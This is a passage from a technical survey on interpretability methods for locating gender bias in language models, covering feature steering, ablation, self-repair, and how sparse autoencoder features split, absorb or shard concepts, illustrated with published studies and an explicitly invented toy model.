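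Anthropic's researchers first tested how strongly they could steer features without damaging the model's knowledge. They varied the steering factor from −20 to 20 and measured accuracy on two benchmarks, MMLU and PubMedQA. Accuracy held up between −5 and 5 and fell sharply outside that range. The researchers were surprised that the range was much the same for all 29 features.

Within it, they measured bias with BBQ (Bias Benchmark for QA), a set of multiple-choice questions covering nine kinds of social bias. They also asked the model for its views on abortion and immigration. The table gives some of the results, using Anthropic's labels for the features.

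| Feature | Change in steering factor | Measure | Change in measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender bias awareness | −5 to 5 | Gender bias | +10% |
| Gender bias awareness | −5 to 5 | Age bias | +13% |
| Multiple perspectives and balance | 0 to 5 | Age bias | −17% |
| Multiple perspectives and balance | 0 to 5 | Disability bias | −7% |
| Pro-life, anti-abortion | −5 to 5 | Anti-immigration answers | +21.6% |
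| Immigrants taking jobs | −5 to 5 | Anti-immigration answers | +3.9% |

Strengthening the feature labelled "gender bias awareness" raised the model's gender bias score, although one might expect it to make the model more careful because the feature is active on discussions of gender bias. Anthropic suggests that the steered model may overemphasise gender in its answers, which the benchmark counts as bias. It also points out that an automated method wrote the labels from the passages in which each feature is active. Such a label describes a topic and does not indicate whether the feature will increase or reduce bias.

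*Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"* (Durmus, 2024) contains an example that fits the first explanation. The experimenters asked the model to complete "I asked the nurse a question, and". Without steering, it gave six completions, five with "she" or "her" and one with "he". At a steering factor of 5, it gave one completion with "she", followed by an explanation that nursing has historically been a female profession but that many nurses are men. At 12, the output was about the shortage of men in elementary teaching instead of the nurse. The example includes only one output at each setting, so it illustrates the effect but does not measure it.

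Strengthening either of two other features, "neutrality and impartiality" or "multiple perspectives and balance", tended to lower the bias scores in all nine BBQ categories. The neutrality feature also slightly reduced the model's accuracy on BBQ, but the multiple-perspectives feature did not. A feature's topic can be a poor guide to its effect, since a general feature reduced gender bias while a gender-related one increased it.

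Steering the feature changed age bias more than gender bias, even though the feature is not necessarily active in discussions of age. Anthropic treats this as an unintended side effect and concludes that steering may not yet be reliable for targeted changes. It reports no comparison with random directions of the same size, which would show how much any disturbance changes the scores. The other 28 features partly make up for this, because steering several of them changed the scores differently or hardly at all.

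Anthropic lists several limits of its steering experiments. Multiple-choice questions capture only a narrow part of a model's behaviour. Anthropic sampled only ten answers per question, so the scores were noisy, especially at steering factors near zero. It steered the model during the user's question as well as during the answer, which may have changed how the model interpreted the question. Adding a fixed amount of a feature may produce internal states that never occur normally. In a small comparison, changing the prompt had side effects similar to those of steering.

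The steering range also limits what this result can show about the cause of a pronoun stereotype. The 10% rise compares a steering factor of −5 with a factor of 5, and neither is the model's normal behaviour. The rise shows that gender bias responds to the feature, but not how much the feature contributes to it without steering.

### The same feature can have different effects

Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) found in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* that a feature rarely has the same effect on every prompt, even though steering with feature i always adds a multiple of the same direction. They took three SAEs, all trained on the same middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, and removed one feature at a time on up to 64 prompts where it was active. They recorded how every logit changed and compared the direction of the change between prompts.

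Most of the tested features were involved in naming the country of a city. The effects had a single consistent direction for 5 of 7,715 features in one SAE, 14 of 1,167 in another and 6 of 1,750 in a third. Between 14% and 36% of the features had effects with some simpler structure, usually spread over several directions. For most of the rest, the effects had no clear pattern.

The variation arises after the SAE's layer. Removing a feature shifts the state along a fixed line, but how later attention and MLP blocks respond to that shift depends on the rest of the prompt. Hoang and colleagues suggest that suppressing a feature for France might favour "Japan" in one sentence and "Spanish" in another. Features that support an operation such as copying varied even more, as expected, because copying "apple" and copying "car" must raise different logits.

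This is less discouraging for gender bias, because Hoang and colleagues compared changes across the whole vocabulary, whereas a pronoun test measures only the difference between two tokens. A feature could affect thousands of other words inconsistently and still raise the odds of "she" every time. That consistency has to be measured separately from the average effect, because a feature that raises the log-odds by 0.3 on half the prompts and lowers them by 0.1 on the other half has the same average as one that always raises them by 0.1. A useful report would therefore include the spread and the share of prompts on which the effect has the expected sign.

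### Why some features are easier to steer with

In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) asked whether they could predict from the dictionary how strongly a feature must be steered. For each feature, they found the smallest steering coefficient that raised a model's rate of refusing requests by ten percentage points. Features whose decoder directions were close to many others tended to need smaller coefficients.

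The crowding around a feature correlated most strongly with the coefficient it needed in layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, where the rank correlation was −0.546. The correlation was −0.288 in layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, and there was no clear relationship in the deepest layer tested in that model. In Qwen3-8B, crowding did not predict which of the responsive features needed the smallest push.

Their explanation is that steering along one direction also moves the state along similar ones. If two decoder directions have a cosine similarity of c, adding α along one adds αc along the other. In layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, the tested features had an average similarity of 0.40 to their nearest neighbours, so a push of 10 would typically add 4 along the neighbour's direction. The easy features also had neighbours about 3.4 times as closely aligned with refusal.

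If this is right, a strong steering effect can be weak evidence for a claim about a single feature. Steering with F might work mainly because its direction overlaps with those of features for "her" or "woman". One could check this by subtracting the part of F's direction that lies along its closest neighbours, then steering with what remains.

Khan and colleagues tested only refusal and only positive steering, so it is unknown whether the pattern holds for pronouns. Their automatic measure of refusal missed about 42% of the refusals that an independent judge found, although they expect this made the correlations look weaker than they are.

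### What counts as equal strength

Stronger interventions usually have bigger effects, so comparing two interventions fairly means matching their strength. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) show in *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes* that how the strengths are matched can change the result. They copied the activations of a fixed group of features between matched sentences, such as one that calls for "is" and one that calls for "are". They did this once with activations from the SAE's own encoder and once with activations they refitted to the same dictionary.

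They then rescaled the refitted version to match the original. One method equalises the total length of the added vectors. Another equalises the effect on the model's whole next-token distribution, measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. On 304 new test inputs for Llama 3.1 8B, the original intervention reversed the model's preference between "is" and "are" in 175 cases. The equal-length version lost 11 of these reversals and gained one elsewhere, while the equal-KL version reproduced every result.

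On 24 inputs about "himself" and "herself", a third method, which equalises the length separately at each token, came closest to the original. Its average difference from the original was 0.012 logits, compared with 0.047 for equal KL divergence and 0.085 for equal total length. The original and refitted changes had nearly the same direction but spread their strength differently across the tokens. The inputs contain explicit gender cues, and Zhang and colleagues stress that they do not test social bias.

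A random direction can serve as a control for F in two ways. If it has the same length as F's direction, the comparison shows whether F's direction affects the pronoun more than others do. Scaling it to change the whole output as much as F's does, measured by KL divergence, shows whether F's effect is unusually concentrated on the pronoun. But the pronouns are part of that output, so matching the total change can hide some of the difference the test is meant to reveal. Reporting both comparisons is safer than relying on one.

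### Why a strong push does not reveal the origin of a bias

Any model whose output vectors for "she" and "he" differ has a direction that shifts its choice between the two pronouns. Let d = u_she − u_he be the difference between those vectors. Leaving normalisation aside, adding αd to the final state raises the log-odds of "she" over "he" by α|d|², where |d| is the length of d. This is positive for any positive α, even in a model with no stereotypes. The existence of such a direction is therefore no evidence about where a bias comes from. The same applies to directions that researchers fit to labelled examples of gender.

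Steering by a fixed amount may not change the bias gap. If an experimenter added 5 to F's activation on every prompt in the invented model, the direct push would raise both occupational averages by 0.5, to +1.7 and −1.1, and the gap would still be 2.8. Any change in the gap would have to come from normalisation or later layers.

A feature may also strongly affect the output through a pathway that the model does not normally use. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work in which patching part of a model's state activated such dormant pathways. Researchers therefore cannot infer what the model does on natural prompts from an intervention alone, or the effect of an intervention from activations on those prompts.

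### Controls for an output-push test

The simplest control replaces F's decoder direction with random directions of the same length. In a space with n dimensions, the direct push of a random unit direction averages zero and has a typical size of |d| / √n. For Gemma-2-2B, where n is 2,304, this is 1/48 of the largest push a unit direction can have, so even a feature with a fairly weak push can exceed it.

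Other features from the same dictionary are a stricter comparison, especially if they are about as active as F on the same prompts. Hoang and colleagues used this control when they removed groups of features that support operations such as copying. In one task, removing nine chosen features cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine others with similar activations left it at 93.6% on average.

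The change should also keep F within the range it reaches on ordinary text. F averages 0.4 after male-stereotyped occupations and 5.5 after "the woman". Raising it from 0.4 to 3.0, its average after female-stereotyped occupations, is a realistic change and directly adds 0.26 to the log-odds. Making "she" as likely as "he" after "mechanic" through the direct push alone would take another 16 units, which would put F at about three times its average after "the woman". An experiment at that strength could succeed without showing how the model normally behaves. Che and Li's feature for admitting ignorance had a large effect only under such strong steering.

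Changing F in both directions helps separate a gender effect from general disruption. Raising F should favour "she", and lowering it should favour "he". If both changes favour "he", the experimenter may only be disrupting the model so much that it defaults to "he". Lowering F has to be tested on prompts where F is active, because an SAE feature's activation cannot normally go below zero.

Finally, the experimenter should measure outputs unrelated to gender, such as the choice between "is" and "are", and the combined probability of "she" and "he". That probability can collapse without the log-odds showing it. If "she" falls from 20% to 0.2% and "he" from 10% to 0.05%, the odds of "she" over "he" double from 2 to 4, although the model has almost stopped using either pronoun.

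## Ablating the unit and checking what else is lost

A push test can succeed even if the model never uses the unit that way on ordinary prompts. Ablation removes what the unit contributes on those prompts. Measuring the bias gap and the factual gap before and after ablation shows how much of the bias depends on the unit and what else the model loses.

### Necessity, sufficiency and selectivity

A unit is *necessary* for the bias to the extent that removing it shrinks the bias gap:

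share removed = (gap before − gap after) / gap before

A unit is *sufficient* to the extent that changing it alone produces the bias. To test this, the experimenter patches the unit's value from a run on a prompt about a nurse into a run on a prompt about a mechanic. The resulting rise in log-odds, divided by the difference in log-odds between the two unpatched runs, is the share of the bias that the unit can produce by itself.

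An ablation is *selective* if it removes a much larger share of the bias gap than of the factual gap and leaves the model's other abilities intact.

A unit can be necessary without being sufficient. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer promotes "Prize" in response to the combination. Corrupting either one breaks the completion, so both are necessary. In a run on random words, restoring the neuron's value from the original prompt produces "Prize", but restoring the head's output does not, because the neuron also needs "Peace". Testing sufficiency one unit at a time therefore misses units that work only in combination.

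The neuron is sufficient because it comes after all the other steps, so its sufficiency does not mean that the bias starts there. A late feature that promotes "she" could pass the same test even if the model had linked nurses with women many layers earlier.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, recommends checking that patching restores the behaviour, that ablation destroys it, and that the effect carries over to new examples. It also recommends patching unrelated states as a control.

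### Choosing the value, the tokens and the set

Zero and mean ablation can have the same effect on the bias gap but different effects on the general lean towards "he". In the invented model, the suspected feature F directly adds 0.30 to the log-odds of "she" after female-stereotyped occupations and 0.04 after male-stereotyped ones. Setting F to zero removes both contributions, while setting it to its overall mean of 1.7 makes each contribution 0.17. Both ablations remove F's direct contribution of 0.26 to the gap, but zero ablation also moves the midpoint between the two groups' log-odds by 0.17 towards "he".

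Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put both choices on one scale. For two matched prompts, let m be the midpoint of the unit's two values, Δ the other prompt's value minus this prompt's value, and v the value the experimenter sets. The dose is

λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

A dose of 1 leaves the unit unchanged, 0 sets it to the midpoint between its values on the two prompts, and −1 gives it the value from the other prompt. If we treat F's average activations of 3.0 and 0.4 as a single pair, zero ablation after "nurse" has a dose of 2 × 1.7 / (−2.6), or about −1.3, slightly more than a full swap. But if F were 3.0 on one prompt and 2.6 on the other, the dose would be 2 × 2.8 / (−0.4) = −14, and zero ablation would remove far more than the difference between the prompts. The dose for mean ablation is near zero on average, but it can also be extreme for pairs with a small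 difference.

Zero is a sensible ablation value for an SAE feature, but a neuron's activation may rarely reach zero on ordinary text. Reporting results for both zero and an alternative value shows whether the conclusion depends on that choice.

The choice of tokens matters, as it does in steering. If the experimenter ablates F only at the last token, later attention layers can still read it at "nurse". Ablating F at every token prevents this.

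Ablating a set of units can reveal effects that single ablations miss, but even if it reduces the bias, some of the units may not matter. Heimersheim and Nanda note that researchers usually don't claim to have found the smallest set that works. To find out which units are needed, the experimenter can restore them one at a time and measure how much of the bias returns.

### How the rest of the model can hide a unit's role

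Backup components can make an ablated unit look less important than it is. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, call this self-repair and measure it as

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the unit's direct effect

If an attention head directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, but removing the head lowers that logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up the other 0.3. This is called self-repair. Ablating each attention head of Pythia-1B over a million tokens of its training text showed self-repair for many heads. The amount varied greatly from token to token, and removing a head sometimes improved the prediction.

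Removing a head usually makes the final state smaller, so normalisation amplifies what remains. Rushing and Nanda attribute possibly 30% of self-repair to this amplification. For one head in a smaller Pythia model, zero ablation reduced the normalising factor on all the tokens where the head's direct effect was largest, and mean ablation reduced it on 98.75% of them.

Another reason the logit falls by less than expected is that some neurons normally cancel part of the head's output. When the head is ablated, they have less to cancel.

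Ahmad and colleagues argue that such cancellation explains compensation generally, and that nothing switches on in response to the damage. They asked four models whether statements were true or false. In Llama 3 8B, swapping the value of one neuron for its value on the opposite statement removed 52.7% of the model's preference for the correct answer. In the other three models, swapping two neurons removed 54–57%. So one or two neurons can account for more than half of an effect, at least on a task this simple.

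They then weakened these neurons' signal in steps and measured the contributions of 81 later units. The contributions of 68 units changed roughly in a straight line, whereas a backup that switches on only after a failure should contribute nothing new at first and then jump. Of the 68, 52 opposed the original neurons, with less opposition as the signal weakened, and 16 reinforced them. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked, possibly because swapping a value, unlike deleting it, need not shrink the final state. The study covers one task and one older circuit in GPT-2, and they chose units whose weights favour words about truth or falsity, so the proportions may differ for gender.

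Whichever explanation is right, ablation measures a unit's net importance after the rest of the model has responded to the removal. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that removing one attention layer led another to contribute more, and it raises the question of which layer is then responsible for the output. It leaves open whether the same happens with features.

To look for compensation, the experimenter can ablate the unit while holding later components at their original values, then let those components respond and compare the results. The experimenter can also ablate likely substitutes together with the unit, and vary the strength of the ablation to see whether the response is gradual or sudden.

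### Removing F from the invented model

The table gives the results of ablating F, and then of ablating F together with nineteen other features. All the numbers are invented.

| Change to the invented model | Bias gap | Share removed | Factual gap | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.8 | | 8.0 | |
| Ablate F | 2.3 | 18% | 7.0 | 12.5% |
| Ablate twenty features | 1.0 | 64% | 5.2 | 35% |

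Removing F lowers the bias gap by 0.5, so F contributes to the bias, but it is not the main cause, since 82% of the gap remains. Of the 0.5 reduction, 0.26 comes from F's direct contribution and 0.24 from its effect through later layers. Here the later layers on balance amplify F's effect instead of compensating for its loss.

Ablating F is not selective either. It removes a somewhat larger share of the bias gap than of the factual gap, but only because the bias gap is smaller. In log-odds, the factual gap shrinks by twice as much. F's activation contrast was also twice as large for explicit gender words (5.2 against 2.6), so each unit of contrast accounts for about 0.19 log-odds in both cases. The invented model seems to use F the same way whether the gender information comes from "woman" or from "nurse".

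A sufficiency test would probably lead to the same conclusion. Suppose that copying F's value of 3.0 into prompts about male-stereotyped occupations changed the log-odds by as much as removing it did, but in the opposite direction. The average log-odds would rise from −1.6 to −1.1, and "he" would still be three times as probable as "she".

The twenty features together account for most of the bias, but removing them also shrinks the factual gap by more than a third. Many tests would miss this loss. If it is equal on both sides, the log-odds of "she" after "the woman" fall from 4.0 to 2.6, so "she" goes from 55 times as probable as "he" to about 13 times, and a test that only checks which pronoun is more probable would show no loss.

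### Ablating neurons in Llama 3.1 8B

Veloso and Schütze designed their GKnow benchmark to detect this kind of loss. Each prompt gives a cue to gender and calls for a gendered answer. The cue and the answer come from two different categories out of five (pronouns, explicit words such as "woman", names, factually gendered nouns and stereotyped terms), which gives 20 combinations. Prompts with a stereotyped cue or answer count as stereotypical, and the rest as factual. The experiments used 6,992 of the benchmark's 91,490 prompts.

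They began with circuits, which are subsets of the connections between attention heads and MLPs. For each combination, they scored the connections with a version of integrated gradients, then tested for sufficiency by finding the smallest set that preserved at least 80% of the model's behaviour with all the others ablated. The circuits for stereotypical and factual prompts overlapped heavily and could often replace each other. In Llama, the circuit for naming the gender of a stereotyped subject, such as a nurse, fully reproduced the model's behaviour when the subject was a pronoun.

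The method may exaggerate the overlap. Veloso and Schütze scored the connections by comparing each prompt with a corrupted one. For a stereotyped subject such as "nurse", the corrupted prompt contained an explicitly male word. As with Vig and colleagues' swaps of "nurse" for "man", this comparison brings factual gender into the stereotypical circuit. Comparing "nurse" with "mechanic" would have avoided this.

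In the neuron experiment, Veloso and Schütze ablated the 50 MLP neurons that contribute most to the expected answer when the model names the gender of a stereotyped subject. They found these neurons with integrated gradients and did not use the corrupted prompts. The table gives the average probability of each answer in per cent, normalized over the three options: expected, opposite and neutral ("they" or "person"). The last column is the expected answer's average divided by the opposite answer's.

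| Prompts and edit (Llama 3.1 8B) | Expected gender | Opposite gender | Neutral | Expected ÷ opposite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotypical, no edit | 67.66 | 28.90 | 3.43 | 2.3 |
| Stereotypical, 50 neurons set to zero | 47.03 | 23.81 | 29.16 | 2.0 |
| Stereotypical, 50 neurons set to their mean | 61.52 | 31.16 | 7.33 | 2.0 |
| Factual, no edit | 91.49 | 7.17 | 1.33 | 12.8 |
| Factual, 50 neurons set to zero | 79.86 | 12.38 | 7.77 | 6.5 |
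| Factual, 50 neurons set to their mean | 88.20 | 9.69 | 2.11 | 9.1 |

Zeroing the neurons lowered the stereotypical answer by 20.6 points and the factual answer by 11.6. Before the edit, the model preferred the expected answer on every factual prompt. Afterward, it preferred the opposite gender on 5.5% of them and the neutral answer on another 5%.

On the stereotypical prompts, the stereotypical and opposite genders both became less likely, and the neutral answer gained all the probability they lost. A neutral answer is reasonable for a nurse, so part of this shift is welcome. But the balance between the two genders fell only from 2.3 to 2.0, while on factual prompts it halved. By that measure, the edit weakened the model's use of factual gender more than its stereotyping.

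This may be because the score used to select neurons, like the one that picked out general neurons in Llama-7B, does not compare the two genders. In OLMo 7B, the study's other model, zeroing only five neurons on pronoun prompts cut the total number of personal pronouns among each prompt's ten most likely next words from 308 to 130, while base-form verbs rose from 232 to 344. The model had become worse at predicting a pronoun where the sentence called for one.

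Setting the neurons to their mean changed the balance on Llama's stereotypical prompts as much as zeroing them did, with less damage to factual gender. Some of the damage from zeroing therefore came from using zero as the replacement value. In OLMo, however, mean ablation lowered the expected answer by 13.9 points on stereotypical prompts and by 32.5 on factual ones.

Veloso and Schütze also looked for neurons specific to the stereotype by keeping only those that ranked high for stereotypical prompts but not for the others. Zeroing 50 of these in Llama raised the stereotypical answer from 67.67% to 67.96% and changed none of the model's final choices. Zeroing random neurons also had almost no effect. The neurons that did affect the stereotype were the ones it shared with factual gender.

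A benchmark that tests only for bias would count the zeroed model as an improvement. Because it contains prompts about nurses but none about sisters, it would show that the stereotypical answer became less likely but miss the other changes. A smaller probability gap between masculine and feminine answers can be misleading in the same way, since a model can achieve it by becoming less certain about everyone's gender. Earlier successes in neuron editing, including Yu and Ananiadou's, relied partly on StereoSet, which has this limitation. When Veloso and Schütze tested on StereoSet, ablating the 50 neurons lowered the stereotypical completion's probability from 65.3% to 62.6%. That change was in the desired direction but not statistically significant, whereas the loss on factual prompts was significant.

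### Ablating features in Gemma-2-9B

Shan and Mueller found a better balance with SAE features. They gave the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B lists of eight names or eight occupations and asked it to label each item "male" or "female". Names were the control, because recognising their usual gender is a legitimate use of gender information. For occupations, they treated an even split between the labels as unbiased and measured the KL divergence from it. An occupation scores 0 if half its labels are female and 1 if all its labels are the same.

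They ranked features either by attribution, which estimates each feature's effect on the probability of the label, or by correlation, which measures how closely its activation follows the label. In each layer they set the top 100 features to zero at the last token of every name or occupation. They did the same on a task that asked for the education level each occupation requires, using official US labour statistics as the reference.

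| Features removed from Gemma-2-9B | Accuracy on names (%) | Gender bias | Education bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.3 | 0.686 | 1.692 |
| Gender of names, by attribution | 88.0 | 0.644 | |
| Gender of names, by correlation | 87.5 | 0.656 | |
| Gender of occupations, by attribution | 87.3 | 0.662 | 2.266 |
| Gender of occupations, by correlation | 87.6 | 0.690 | 1.650 |
| Education of occupations, by attribution | | 0.619 | 2.969 |
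| Education of occupations, by correlation | | 0.656 | 1.172 |

Removing the attribution features for names gave the best balance, lowering gender bias by 6.1% and raising accuracy on names by 0.8%. Shan and Mueller conclude that the model's mechanisms for stereotyping and for recognising gender are largely independent.

The effect is very small, though. Scores for most of the 41 occupations did not change. Nearly all of the average reduction came from "cook", which fell by 0.59, and "CEO" and "supervisor", which each fell by 0.54. Each occupation appeared eight times, and a fall of 0.54 is what results when one of eight identical labels changes. The fall of 0.59 matches one change among seven. The 6.1% reduction may therefore result from about three changed labels out of 328.

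The rise in accuracy is also odd. The removed features had the largest estimated effect on labelling names, so removing them should have made the model worse at it. Perhaps other features compensated, or the model became less confident without changing its answers, a change that accuracy does not measure. In either case, the result is weaker evidence of independence than it appears.

Removing features chosen by attribution can make bias worse. For education, it raised bias by 75.5%, while removing the features chosen by correlation lowered it by 30.7%. Shan and Mueller call this failure "prior collapse" because the model fell back on its most common answer, a bachelor's degree, regardless of the job. Before the ablation, it answered "Bachelor" for teachers 75% of the time and "Master" 25% of the time. Afterward, it always answered "Bachelor". The removed features apparently helped the model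 tell occupations apart.

Removing features chosen for one task can also change bias on another. Removing the attribution features for the gender of occupations left accuracy on names unchanged but raised education bias by 34%. Removing the education features lowered gender bias by 9.7%, more than removing any set of gender features in the table. If a set of gender features contained the specific cause of the stereotype, removing it should lower gender bias more than removing a set chosen for something else.

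The most influential gender features that Shan and Mueller could interpret responded to dates and numbers, programming syntax and technical language rather than to gender. Shan and Mueller suggest that the model associates formal language with competence, and competence with demographic groups. A simpler possibility is that the features help the model follow the strict list format of the prompts. This is supported by the effect of removing the attribution features for the gender of occupations. The perplexity of the output rose by 70.5%, meaning that the text was much less predictable to another language model, although the labels mostly remained valid.

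When the model had to write the label before the word instead of after it, removing gender features still lowered bias but usually reduced accuracy on names too, so the ablation was less selective with this prompt.

The strongest evidence for these features comes from WinoGender, where the model must work out whom a pronoun refers to. In 240 of the 720 sentences, the pronoun contradicts the stereotype for the occupation. Ablating attribution features for the gender of occupations in every other layer raised accuracy on these sentences from 69.6% to 79.6%. The published figures imply that accuracy on the sentences that fit the stereotype fell only from about 87% to 85%, so the gap between the two groups shrank from roughly 17 points to 5.

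This is a substantial improvement on a different task from the one used to choose the features, and it did not come from a general loss of ability. But it is little evidence about which features were responsible, because the correlation features, the features on both lists, and the attribution features left after removing the overlap all scored between 78.3% and 78.9% on the same sentences. Ablating equally active features unrelated to gender, as a control, would show whether the improvement depends on gender features.

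### Why these results do not rank features above neurons

The two ablation studies differ in almost every respect that could affect their results, so comparing them does not establish that neurons mix stereotype with factual gender while features separate them. SHIFT's results with classifiers also point toward that conclusion.

| | Veloso and Schütze | Shan and Mueller |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 7B | Gemma-2-9B, instruction-tuned |
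| Units removed | 50 neurons in total | 100 features in every layer |
| Factual control | Probabilities after pronouns, names and words such as "sister" | Accuracy in labelling names |
| Measure of bias | Probability of the stereotypical answer | Distance from an even split of labels |

The apparent difference in selectivity between the neurons and the features could come from the controls alone. Llama still preferred the expected answer on every factual prompt after mean ablation of ten neurons, and on 98.9% of them after mean ablation of 50. Ablating those neurons therefore also looks harmless when judged by accuracy, the measure Shan and Mueller used for their features. The features might look less selective if they were judged by probabilities.

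The effects also differ in size. An edit that barely changes the bias will usually barely change anything else, so factual gender is easier to preserve when the bias falls by 6% than when it falls by a third. Shan and Mueller could not repeat their ablations on Llama because the available SAEs gave attribution scores that were zero or too low to use, so there are no feature results for the model where neurons did badly.

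A fair test would ablate neurons and features in the same model, on the same prompts and at the same tokens. The experimenter would select both kinds of unit by their estimated effect on the difference between "nurse" and "mechanic" prompts, using one set of occupations for selection and another for measuring the results. The prompts would include names as well as words like "sister". The experimenter would record log-odds, accuracy, the total probability of the two pronouns, and performance on unrelated tasks, and would leave the SAE's error term in place when ablating features.

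The experimenter should ablate increasingly large sets of units, rather than a fixed 50 or 100, and after each ablation plot the share of the factual gap lost against the share of the bias gap removed. Random sets of equally active units would provide a baseline. If removing half the bias gap also removed 10% of the factual gap with features and 30% with neurons, features would be more selective at that point, regardless of how many units were ablated. If the curves for features and neurons crossed, the better unit would depend on how much of the bias one wanted to remove.

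## Whether one feature holds the concept

The suspected feature F comes from the dictionary that one SAE learned in a single training run. Another SAE, trained on the same activations with more features or different starting weights, would divide those activations differently. If it had no feature like F, the claim that F contributes to the bias would be partly about the first SAE, not only about the language model.

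Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, call a set of units canonical if it is unique (no other set would do as well), complete (it leaves nothing out) and atomic (its members do not divide into smaller ones). Anyone who speaks of a model's "gender feature" assumes something close to a canonical set.

### Splitting, absorption and sharding

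*Splitting* occurs when one feature in a small dictionary becomes several more specific features in a wider one. A feature for female words might become one feature for pronouns, one for names and one for relatives such as "sister". Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found a mild case in Gemma-2-2B, where one feature is active on tokens beginning with a lowercase "l" and another on those beginning with a capital "L". They consider this fairly harmless because both features are easy to find. To detect a split, they train a classifier for the concept on the best single feature, then on the best two, and so on, and check whether each extra feature clearly improves it. The same procedure would show how many features a dictionary uses for "female".

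*Absorption* is harder to notice. A general feature fails to activate on some of the cases it should cover because a more specific feature activates instead. The sparsity penalty causes this. Suppose a model represents "sister" as g + s, where g is a direction for "female", s is a direction for the rest of the word's meaning, and the two are perpendicular unit vectors. With one feature for each direction, both activations are 1, so their sum, which SAE training penalizes, is 2. A single feature pointing along g + s can reproduce the same vector with an activation of √2, or about 1.41, as long as the general female feature is inactive on "sister". This gives an equally good reconstruction with a lower penalty.

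Chanin and colleagues tested this on artificial data with four known directions. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently. But when one direction occurred only alongside a second, the SAE learned a general feature for the second that didn't activate when the first was present, and a specific feature for the first that contained both directions.

Chanin and colleagues then found absorption in Gemma-2-2B. One feature is active on most tokens that start with "s" but not on "short", which activates a feature for that word instead. The word feature's direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the direction for an initial "s", about a fifth of the general feature's. But the word feature is about five times as active, so it contributes a similar amount along the initial-"s" direction. Ablating it had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the first letter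 of "short". The effect disappeared when they first removed the initial-"s" component from the feature's direction. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, and more of it in wider and sparser ones. They list tracking bias among the uses of SAEs that absorption makes unreliable.

Their proof requires the general concept to be present whenever the specific one is. "Sister" always means someone female, but a nurse can be a man. Absorption, however, depends on the model's state, not on the facts about nurses. If the state at "nurse" always contains some of the female direction, a nurse feature can absorb it. F would then be inactive at "nurse", and ablating it there would not remove the stereotype. Ablating the nurse feature would remove the stereotype, but also the model's information about the job. SHIFT could have the same problem, since Marks and colleagues deliberately kept a feature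 that is active on "nurse" and "RN".

*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) uses the term *sharding* for cases where several features have nearly the same decoder direction, but each is active only in some context unrelated to what the direction represents. Its example is a colour direction divided among features that also depend on something else, such as gendered language. A female direction could be divided the same way, with one feature active in biographies and another in dialogue. An experimenter whose prompts all resembled biographies would find the first feature but miss the second.

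Zhang and Wang give an example from Pythia-160M in which one feature is active around "the" and another around possessives such as "whose". In the sample, the first was active 316 times and the second 57 times, but they were active together only 7 times. Even so, their decoder directions have a cosine similarity of 0.74. Zhang and Wang added each direction to the model's state on 18 prompts where neither feature was active. Both raised the logit of the word "aim", by 0.56 and 0.61 on average, and their effects on the output were nearly parallel. This is one pair tested on a few prompts, but it shows that two features active in separate contexts can have almost the same effect on the output.

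Zhang and Wang measured how common such overlap is by comparing decoder directions in more than 600 SAEs from seven families. They counted two features as redundant if the cosine similarity of their directions was above 0.7. They also ranked features by dominance, a feature's average share of the total activation on an input. In the median SAE, features in the most dominant quarter had 1.64 times as many redundant partners as the average active feature, and the ratio was above 1 in 71.5% of SAEs. Among pairs with similar directions, 21.5% were active at largely separate positions, which fits sharding. In another 15.3%, one feature's positions fell largely within the other's, which is compatible with absorption.

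The similarity threshold of 0.7 is loose, since two unit vectors that just meet it share only about half their squared length. Many of these pairs are therefore similar but not duplicates. Still, the pattern makes it harder to trace a bias to a single feature, because the features that stand out most are also the most likely to have similar counterparts.

### F in a wider dictionary

Suppose someone trains a wider dictionary on the invented model, and F becomes three features. All the numbers in the table are invented.

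| Change to the invented model | Bias gap | Reduction | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.8 | | |
| Ablate F (original dictionary) | 2.3 | 0.5 | 18% |
| Ablate the best of the three features (wider dictionary) | 2.6 | 0.2 | 7% |
| Ablate all three features (wider dictionary) | 2.3 | 0.5 | 18% |

An experimenter who tested features one at a time, using only the wider dictionary, would report that the most important gender feature accounts for 7% of the bias gap. With only the original dictionary, the figure would be 18%. Both figures are correct for the same model, but each depends on how finely the SAE happened to divide the signal.

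Ablating the right three features together in the new dictionary gives the same reduction of 0.5. This is evidence that F corresponded to something in the model, though not to the main cause of the bias. An experimenter would have to measure the factual gap again before calling the group selective.

A safer way to find the right three features is to start from prompts where F used to be active and estimate by attribution which features in the new dictionary now affect the pronoun there. Searching for features whose decoder directions resemble F's would work for a clean split, but it could miss a feature that had absorbed part of F. In Gemma, the "short" feature supplied most of the first-letter information the model needed, but its similarity was 0.12, so a search with a threshold of 0.7 would have missed it.

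### Why a larger dictionary does not settle the matter

Leask and colleagues tested in two ways whether a large enough dictionary would stop changing and reveal the model's real units. The first, which they call stitching, copies a feature from a larger dictionary into a smaller one and measures the reconstruction error. If the error falls, the feature carries information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If it rises, the smaller dictionary already had that information, and the copied feature duplicates it.

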